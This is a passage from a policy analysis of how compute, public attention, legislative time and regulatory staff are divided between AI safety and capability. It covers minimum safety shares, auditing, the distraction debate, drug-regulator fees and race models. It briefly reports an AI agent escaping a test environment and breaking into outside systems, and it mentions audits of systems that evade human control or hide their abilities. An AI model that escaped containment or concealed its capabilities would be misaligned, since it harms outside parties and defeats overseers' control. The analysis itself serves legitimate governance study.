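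Suppose the regulator keeps capability research at 50 percent of compute and raises safety to 14.5 percent. With this spillover, capability research advances as though it had 50 + 0.2 × 14.5 = 52.9 percent of compute. In the reference case, the figure is 51 percent. The pace rises by about 2 percent, and the final level of capability arrives about six days early. The chance of catastrophe is 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without the spillover.

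The spillover has a much larger effect on what the regulator could have done. Because better models arrive sooner, customers lose less than the regulator had allowed for. If it had known this, it could have given safety more compute within the same limit and reduced the risk by another 5.4 points. In the ten possibilities without a spillover, not knowing how safety research worked left the risk at most 0.15 points higher than it could have been at the same budget. In this exercise, finding out whether safety work speeds up capability is more useful than finding out whether safety work is unusually productive.

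This is almost the reverse of the worry about RLHF, since here the spillover reduces what a lab gives up to work on safety. Habryka argued that RLHF made ChatGPT popular and so attracted billions of dollars to AI. Gan's model gives a different result because it leaves out effects like this. Its supply of compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab discovers, so safety work can't attract investment. It also has only one lab, so no rival can copy the result.

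### Minimum shares

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government set minimum shares by law. In its main example, AI companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. They could meet the safety requirement by doing safety research that they publish or by donating the compute to outside nonprofits. The one-third rule for research budgets protects only safety's share, whereas this proposal also protects the customers' share.

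The proposal sets shares of compute, so the amount each use receives can still grow. If a lab's compute rises from 100 units to 800 in 18 months, capability research with a 5 percent share would have 40 units by the end, a little less than the 50 it started with in Gan's reference case.

The AI Futures Project assumes that 25 percentage points of compute used for safety would help capability research as much as 5 extra points used for capability, the same one-fifth spillover that Gan uses. With that spillover, a 90 percent cut to capability compute would leave capability research advancing as though it had 10 percent of compute instead of 51. Gan's formula then gives a finish in month 28, about ten months late. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

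The AI Futures Project doesn't think this is the best way to slow down, because most of the extra time would come while models were still fairly weak. It would rather have that time later, when the risks are higher and the models can help with alignment. It would eventually prefer a legal limit on risk, such as 1 percent a month, with independent assessors judging whether companies stay below it. Gan's best plans instead cut capability research mainly at the start, because an early cut delays every later stage and gives safety researchers more time before each one. Which timing is better depends mostly on how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve, and neither side has measured this.

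Another proposal, from the think tank IFP, would take effect only after automated AI research had passed a defined risk threshold. The government would then create incentives for companies to move compute and staff out of the riskiest research and into new applications, safety work or making society more resilient. This requires no sacrifice if the danger never comes, but it depends on people noticing in time that the threshold has been passed. The AI Futures Project warns that people may still be arguing about whether AI has reached one milestone when it has already passed more dangerous ones. Partly for this reason, it wants companies to start testing a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now.

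### Telling safety compute from capability compute

A minimum share is useful only if someone can check it. Outsiders can count chips, and cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers, as Gan notes. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder. Work such as process supervision can serve both, and records of chip use would look the same whichever one the lab intended.

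Labs may also lack the records. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6 percent estimate relies on labels that staff applied as best they could for one week. Some uses, such as monitoring, don't fit either label. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring system reviewed more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 0.002 percent of them, IT之家 reports. Monitoring takes compute and prevents harm, but it isn't research, so a minimum share for safety would need a rule about whether to count it.

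To discourage companies from using safety compute for capability research, the AI Futures Project proposes making them publish the code and results of all work done with that compute. A company that broke the rule would pay the full cost of the research but share the benefit with its rivals, so it would have little reason to cheat. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published everything except sensitive details, such as a model's architecture.

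This seems the most practical answer so far, but it has drawbacks. Companies may keep their newest models and code out of safety experiments for fear of leaks, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models that matter most. Any capability advances from the work would also reach less careful developers. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies used all of it for capability, and raise it only if the work improved safety more than capability.

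The minimum share for customers has loopholes too. A lab could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the lab's models and count this as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban labs from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would give auditors as much access as employees have.

Access on that scale is possible, but it may not let the public check the result. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".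 An audit of safety compute would face the same conflict, because the details that show an experiment's purpose are often the ones a rival would want.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures such as the share of its compute that goes to safety. Industry-wide commitments are weaker. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but Gan points out that the accord does not specify how much compute should go to safety.

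Even a perfect audit would measure only how much compute safety research used. If Anthropic is right that safety research usually needs less compute than capability research, a company could meet a 25 percent minimum by running the same safety experiments on far more chips than the experiments need. Customers and capability researchers would lose the use of those chips, and safety researchers would learn hardly anything more.

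## Public attention and the capacity of regulators

A legal minimum for safety compute would need voters who want it, legislators who find time to pass it and officials who can enforce it. Attention, time and staff are limited, and each side of the AI debate accuses the other of using them up. The best-known complaint is that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fraud.

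### Two claims about distraction

In May 2023 leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The next month *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes and criticises their editorial. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

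The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Warnings of catastrophe attract the attention of the public, the press and politicians.
2. These people have only so much attention to give to AI.
3. The warnings therefore take attention away from present harms.
4. Rules and money follow attention.
5. Present harms therefore get fewer rules and less money than they otherwise would.

The second step is the fixed-total premise, which Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* defends on the grounds that "humans and their institutions have finite attention". Attention is finite, but the third step also requires the single-source and no-spillover premises. Someone who spends an hour reading about rogue AI may have taken that hour from football rather than from reading about other AI risks, and may come away more worried about AI in general.

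In another version of the argument, talk of catastrophe makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment, and the excitement then draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, which then led to more worry about catastrophe, rather than the reverse. AI companies also often talk about immediate harms, because those harms hurt their brands. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract people from present harms.

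Some make the reverse claim, that attention to present harms crowds out attention to catastrophic risks. The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* calls the original complaint "a distraction from the real issue of possible extinction". It argues that laws already cover many current harms, while few rules deal with threats to everyone.

People who make these two claims agree that attention is a fixed pie but disagree about which causes deserve more of it. Much of that disagreement is about the size of the risks. Attention to catastrophe is wasted if the chance of it is negligible, even when no other cause loses attention, but if the chance is 10 percent, catastrophe deserves a lot of attention even if other causes get somewhat less. Price reasonably asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them, but whether people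 can do so in practice is an empirical question.

### What warnings do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct test. It reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

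Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about individual readers, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

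| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that clearly passes the usual threshold of 0.05. The one decrease, a drop of 0.42 in the second study, just misses the threshold. It would be a real distraction effect if it replicated, but it didn't reappear in the larger third study. Judging by its figures, that study has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way,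 so a true drop of more than about 0.2 would be surprising.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants also thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them, regardless of which headlines they had read.

Participants in the experiment read five headlines once, which is very different from a year of front-page coverage, and none had to choose which harm a government should tackle first. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully says that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

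### The case for a fixed agenda

Research on agenda-setting, the study of how issues come to seem important, gives more support to the fixed-pie assumption. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that issues compete because every stage of politics has limited room. An American network newscast covered 12 to 15 stories in about 22 minutes, and the front page of the *New York Times* had space for about eight. Cable channels and newsletters had increased the volume of news, but Zhu saw little evidence that people cared about more issues as a result. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

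Zhu turned this into a model of how public concern moves between issues:

change in P = b × sum of (M × Qᵢ) − c × sum of (Nᵢ × P)

P is the share of people who call an issue the most important problem facing the country, and Qᵢ is the share who choose a rival issue i. M and Nᵢ are the amounts of recent news about the issue and its rival, while b and c measure how strongly people respond to that news. The first term represents people who switch to the issue from its rivals because of news about it, and the second represents people who switch from the issue to its rivals.

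Zhu tested the model on the US budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using 48 weeks of news and 16 polls from June 1990 to April 1991. As the model predicted, news about the deficit and news about the war each drew people away from the other issue, with about equal strength. The recession did not fit the model, because news about the deficit or the war made people more worried about the economy. Zhu's explanation is that reporters covering those stories often speculated about the economic damage.

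Zhu concludes that competition is the norm because four of the six relationships between the issues fit the theory. But only two of those four were statistically significant, and the two that did not fit were significant in the opposite direction. The three issues also accounted for only about 40 percent of poll responses, so people could have been moving to and from issues outside the model.

Later work supports Zhu more strongly. According to CityU CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0*, a study of 60 years of the American public agenda found that competition between issues prevailed over cooperation and coexistence. Parts of a single story can also compete for attention. In the four months after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, media attention to the government's part in the disaster displaced attention to the ferry's owner, and vice versa.

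These findings seem to conflict with those of Hoes and Gilardi because the studies measure different things. Respondents to Zhu's polls named the most important problem, so the shares must sum to 100 percent, and one issue's share can rise only if another's falls. Hoes and Gilardi asked respondents to rate each harm separately, so all the ratings can rise together.

Suppose that 10 percent of voters call AI fraud the country's most important problem and 5 percent choose AI catastrophe. After a frightening incident, 9 percent choose fraud and 20 percent choose catastrophe. Fraud has lost a tenth of its share, but the voters who switched may be just as worried about it as before. Fraud has lost ground if politicians act only on the top issue, but not if they act on any issue that worries enough people.

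AI harms may also behave more like the recession than like the deficit. A story about an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers is about loss of control, but it also reminds readers of ordinary cybercrime. Zhu cites a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases that found coverage of one either reinforced coverage of another or had no effect on it.

### Money and policy after the warnings of 2023

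Limited early evidence suggests that funding for groups working on present harms grew after the spring of 2023, whereas the distraction argument, if right about institutions, implies that these groups should have struggled. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also focuses on present harms, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

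Grants take months to arrange, so some of these decisions may have begun before the warnings, and nobody knows what the groups would have received without the warnings. Google search data has a similar weakness. In data from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright. For most other topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that no hidden factor drove several kinds of interest at once, an assumption that is unlikely to hold in a year when AI was constantly in the news.

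Policy documents can cover both kinds of harm. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, held a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk were about extreme risks, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. The summit is the best example of displacement from that year because a two-day meeting has a fixed agenda, but a meeting matters much less than a law or a budget.

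### Concern grows faster than legislative time

Public concern about AI has grown a great deal. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, whereas campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. If they are right, publicity about present harms may recruit people who later worry about catastrophe too, rather than crowding out that concern.

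Events in 2026 brought AI safety the attention that the campaigns had not. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July and broke into outside systems, and members of Congress introduced several bills on the security of advanced AI the same month. In September, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic went viral because it came with a warning about existential risk, and Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding safeguards nevertheless stalled in Congress.

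Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of AI bills in the two chambers of Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, notes that 11 had cleared committee in the House of Representatives over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders to hold a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. With elections in November, Congress had little time left on its calendar.

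Legislative time is closer to a fixed pie than public concern is, but it is scarce mainly for bills that somebody opposes. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, though a single objection blocks this route. In January 2026 it used a fast-track procedure to pass the DEFIANCE Act, on AI-enabled sexual exploitation, without opposition, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Those bills then needed debate and a vote, so they had to compete with other business for time.

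Bills on present harms have done better in Congress than bills on catastrophic risk, but opposition to the safety bills explains more of this difference than present harms crowding them out. Besides the progress of the DEFIANCE Act, December 2025 saw a House subcommittee advance over a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of them covering chatbots. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. The DEFIANCE Act took hardly any time from the safety bills, and even if Congress had had nothing else to do in January, the objections that stopped those bills in September would have remained.

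While Congress stalled, states went ahead with their own laws, and Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Fifty state legislatures together have far more time than Congress alone. A federal law that stops states from acting would reduce the legislative time available for AI, a loss that people rarely consider when they argue about such laws. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 would have blocked new state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reports for advanced AI. By December, none of the three leading bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

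### What a regulator can handle

Passing a law takes legislative time once, but enforcing it takes staff every year. This leads to another form of the fixed-pie argument, that an agency can handle only so many cases, so new rules for frontier models (the most advanced models) leave fewer staff to pursue fraud or discrimination.

Suppose a consumer agency has 60 investigators who handle 300 complaints about AI fraud a year. A new law makes the agency review frontier models, which takes up 12 investigators, so it can now handle only 240 complaints. If the law pays for 12 more investigators, the agency can still handle 300. If the law instead gives the reviews to a separate office with its own budget, fraud work may not change unless that office hires away some of the agency's investigators.

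The offices that now evaluate frontier models are mostly separate from those that police harms such as discrimination and fraud. Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on uses such as hiring. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models but don't police discrimination or fraud. In these cases, the premise that both kinds of work draw on a single source fails within the agency, although the offices still compete with others for public money.

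Government AI offices are small for the work that some people want them to do. In 2025 the EU AI Office had a little over 125 staff, and the UK institute had about £66 million a year. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor $10 million for 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a compulsory check before release binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI can examine four models a year and the labs release ten, it must delay six releases, examine each model less carefully or let some through unexamined.

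Some checks can address both bias and loss of human control, which weakens the no-spillover premise. In TIME, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued for independent audits of AI companies because audits had uncovered bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that evade human control. An auditor with access to a company's records, staff and models can look for both problems. The tests differ, though, and an expert in discrimination law can't necessarily tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

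Governments can also reduce regulators' work instead of adding staff. *AI Could Break Things* argues that many feared uses of AI would make an old problem worse, and that fixing the old problem often takes fewer resources than fighting over the model. Better ventilation and wastewater monitoring would make an AI-designed virus less dangerous, and would also reduce deaths from flu. Caller ID that is harder to fake would hinder phone fraud whether or not the voice came from an AI. Less then depends on a regulator's examination of each model. By the post's own account, this approach helps less with the possibility of AI systems escaping human control, which frontier rules are mainly meant to address.

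### How drug companies came to pay for their regulator

American drug regulation shows how far a government can enlarge a regulator's capacity, and what may go wrong. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few reviewers, and companies waited years for decisions. Companies wanted faster reviews and patients wanted new drugs, but Congress didn't want to pay for more staff.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs if the agency promised to meet deadlines. The fee for a full application was about $100,000 in the first year and more than $4 million by 2025. Companies owe it even if the FDA rejects the drug. To stop Congress from replacing its own money with the fees, the law allowed the FDA to collect them only if public spending on drug review stayed above a minimum that rose with inflation.

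The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the number of reviewers had grown by 77 percent in the first eight years. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Safety review and commercial success had become complements, because a company that paid for more reviewers could sell its drugs sooner.

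The same audit found that drug review crowded out some of the FDA's other work. The FDA had to keep up its spending on drug review to collect the fees, and Congress did not always raise the agency's budget enough to cover rising pay, so the FDA spent less on other activities. The total still grew, but part of the growth in drug review came at the expense of work that brought in no fees. A fee for reviewing frontier models could similarly reduce enforcement against fraud if one agency did both and had to maintain its spending only on model review.

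Critics also object that a regulator who depends on companies' money will favour those companies. The fee doesn't buy approval, since the FDA keeps it whether or not it approves the drug. Industry influence comes more through the review deadlines, which the FDA negotiates with drug companies every five years before Congress renews the law. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. The auditors' figures are less alarming. About 3.1 percent of new drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons in the eight years before the law, and about 3.5 percent in the eight years after it.

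The objection is probably stronger for AI. Many companies pay drug fees, so the FDA can risk annoying any one of them, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. If each paid a fifth of an office's budget, losing one lab's fee would mean losing a fifth of the staff. A fixed annual charge, set by law and unconnected to how quickly the office approves models, would reduce that pressure. The burden would be light. An office with a $100 million annual budget would cost each of five labs $20 million, or 0.04 percent of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

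### New duties and the money for them

A law that gives a regulator new duties without new staff requires capacity the regulator doesn't have. Drafts of the main US frontier AI bill show how easily this can happen.

The June 2026 discussion draft known as GAAIA would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. That is ten times what Congress gave CAISI's predecessor in 2024, but less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone. Congress has to appropriate the money separately, and it often appropriates less than it authorises. The House Science Committee also advanced an Obernolte bill that month to write the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

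In July, Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* found that the bill established this office in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorised no money for the office, gave it no special hiring power, and let it charge only very limited fees. The Under Secretary would still have had to license outside auditors, receive companies' safety plans and incident reports, and advise on emergency orders to suspend models. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists three sets of regulations due within 180 days, but finding and vetting an Under Secretary can take longer than that.

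Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two others. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they would need very different numbers of officials. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent organisations for the testing, so the government would need fewer testers but would have to oversee those organisations. The MONITOR Act would also require official approval before each release, so a staff shortage would delay releases. That might give AI companies a reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator, as drug companies did.

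New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, puts the state's oversight of frontier developers in an office within the Department of Financial Services rather than in a new agency. The department has long recovered its running costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. The office starts with managers, lawyers and a working system for charging companies, but it still has to find people who understand frontier models.

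The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Courts and victims' lawyers would handle these cases, adding enforcement that doesn't depend on how many staff a regulator has. But liability works mainly after the harm, and courts can't compensate anyone if a catastrophe leaves no one to bring a case.

### The same few experts

Money can't quickly solve the shortage of people who know how frontier models work. Regulators, labs and outside auditors all want to hire them, and new experts take years to train, as in safety research generally. The GAAIA draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the standard federal scale allows, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced omitted this provision. By then, CAISI had lost Chris Fall, as well as Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

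Demand for qualified safety auditors can also grow much faster than supply. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Suppose 100 people are qualified to lead such audits, of whom 60 work at labs, 25 at auditing firms and 15 for governments. If auditing firms need 45 to meet the deadline, they have to hire 20 from labs and governments, because nobody can train 20 more by December. Hiring even ten from governments would leave only five qualified officials to judge whether the audits were any good. Hiring from labs would mostly remove people who already work on safety there.

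The supply of experts is a fixed pie for a year or two, and how it is divided matters more than usual. If ten experts leave a lab's safety team to audit five labs, they may prevent more harm than before, because they can report what they find to someone outside the company. Experts who leave a regulator for a lab may do excellent work there, but the regulator then has to rely on the lab's account of that work.

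## Races and growth when resources can expand

Given ten years instead of one, labs and regulators can train more experts, build more data centres and raise more money, so safety and capability can both have more resources than before. Formal models of AI races and of economic growth don't generally support the conclusion that a larger total reduces the danger. It lowers the risk in some models and raises it in others.

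A made-up formula shows how it can go either way. Suppose a lab divides its resources between safety and speed, meaning work that gets a powerful system built sooner, and the chance that the system causes a disaster is

risk = speed / (speed + 4 × safety)

If a lab puts 80 units into speed and 20 into safety, the risk is 80 / (80 + 80), or 50 percent. The lab then gets 50 more units.

| Use of the 50 new units | Speed | Safety | Risk |
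|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| All on speed | 130 | 20 | 62% |
| Same split as before | 120 | 30 | 50% |
| Half on each | 105 | 45 | 37% |

Under this formula, risk depends only on the ratio of safety to speed. That ratio starts at 1 to 4, so risk falls only if more than a fifth of the increase goes to safety. In the third row, the lab raises its safety budget by half, but its risk does not fall.

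Total compute also grows in Gan's model, but a regulator sets the shares, whereas in a race each firm sets its own while trying to beat the others.

### More resources for each racer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each split limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build AGI. Safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once built, but it delays AGI. Two of the four premises from the first section still hold within each firm, because resources for safety come only from speed and do nothing to increase it.

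They vary resources in two ways. In the first, the industry's total is fixed and more firms share it. Each firm then puts a larger share of its own resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In the second, the number of firms is fixed and each firm gets more resources. AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of catastrophe falls if the number of firms is below a critical number and rises if it is above.

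Firms expect to gain from AGI on average below the critical number and to lose above it, but they race even when they expect to lose. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar result, in which a catastrophe harms the winner and the loser alike and so cancels out when a racer compares coming first with coming second.

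A simpler race than theirs, with invented numbers, shows why extra resources have opposite effects on the two sides of the critical number. Each firm puts a share s of its resources R into speed. It then builds AGI at a rate of s × R per year, and that AGI is disastrous with probability s. The first firm to build safe AGI gains 1, and a disaster costs every firm 1. The expected payoff of firm i is

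[ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) − sum of all firms' s² ] / [ d/R + sum of all firms' s ]

The discount rate, d, measures how impatient the firms are. The table gives the risk when d is 0.05 and the firms are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none has a reason to change its share.

| Firms | Average value of AGI to a firm | Risk if R = 0.05 | Risk if R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Positive | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | Zero | 25% | 25% |
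| 6 | Negative | 27% | 29% |

Resources (R) appear in the formula only as d/R, where d is the firms' impatience, so multiplying resources by ten affects the firms' choices in the same way as dividing their impatience by ten. Two firms that look forward to AGI hurry partly because they don't want to wait for it. With more resources AGI is close anyway, so extra care delays it less and they take more care. Six firms that expect to lose from AGI go slowly partly to put it off. They become less cautious when resources grow, because holding back then delays AGI less.

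### Limits, mergers and promises

These results complicate the case for restricting compute. A limit on each firm's resources delays AGI in either case, but it makes AGI safer only above the critical number. Below that number, it leaves firms with fewer resources for safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capability.

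A government would have to know whether the number of firms was above or below the critical number. In the invented race, the critical number is 2 + 1/L, where L is a firm's loss from a disaster divided by its gain from winning. It is three if the loss equals the gain, and six if the loss is a quarter of the gain. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, which could be above or below the critical number, and L depends on how a few executives value winning against catastrophe.

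Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also argue that a firm gives its rivals a reason to slow down if it can convincingly commit to a slower, safer pace, and that a cautious government project can have the same effect. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may call for regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to keep up, which would explain why some ask for limits while spending billions on the race.

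Such a promise is hard to make believable. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined it, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms in this position. Both advance at the same fixed speed and can only continue or stop for good, so the model has no safety budget and no growing pool of resources. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop after a limited distance. If the news travels slowly enough, or if each firm has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster news doesn't always help, because it also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

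More competition doesn't always make firms move faster. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, sometimes for longer than would be best for the firms as a group. A race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are similar. This seems relevant to today's AI labs, whose systems are rather similar.

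### Spending better safety methods on speed

Better methods give a lab more to divide between safety and performance, just as a bigger budget does. Companies may put the whole gain into performance, as with the hypothetical breakthrough in the first section. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* attributes this to risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. A cyclist who wears a helmet may ride a little faster, but this usually offsets only part of the helmet's benefit. Companies are more likely to offset the whole benefit of a safety improvement because they are trying to beat their rivals.

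An early race model lets us work out how much they would use. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. But with n equal teams, the team wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

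s = μ / (e × n)

With five teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the five merged into two, the risk would fall to 50 percent.

Growth in capability may not reduce the risk. If every team's capability rises by the same amount, the gaps between teams stay the same, and so does the risk. If every team's capability doubles, the gaps double too, so cutting corners is less likely to decide the race and the risk falls to 60 percent.

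Armstrong and colleagues don't include a safety breakthrough in their model, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a discovery makes every system safer without reducing performance. Winning the race is worth more when the AI is safer, so each team has more reason to skimp on safety in order to win. The table shows the new equilibrium with five teams.

| Discovery | Safety the teams pay for | Total safety | Risk |
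|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Adds 0.1 to safety for free | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Adds 0.3 to safety for free | 0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Halves the performance cost of safety | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |

The teams trade all of the small free safety gain for performance. The larger gain helps only because they run out of safety to give up. Halving the performance lost to safety works better than either, because it halves what a team gains by cutting corners. Whether a safety method reduces risk in a race therefore depends on how it changes the gain from cutting corners, as well as on how much safer it makes a system.

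The Trager model has a similar threshold. Once companies reach a "performance boundary", where more performance is prohibitively expensive, they can't use a safety gain to go faster, so the gain always reduces risk. Oddly, this means small safety improvements may help most when companies don't care about safety, because such companies have already pushed performance as far as they can. In some versions of the model, a safety improvement even raises total risk. But this requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins, and the model's developers think it highly unlikely in practice. They also assume that safety research doesn't move the boundary. If it also improved performance, as people say RLHF did, companies at the boundary could speed up again.

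Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with the slightest lead is certain to win, which makes their race unusually harsh. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and find that races are usually less dangerous when small leads matter less. Armstrong and colleagues had also found that teams generally take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But with more luck involved, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

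Even giving the extra resources only to careful developers may not help. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety unless those developers care much more about it than their competitors do.

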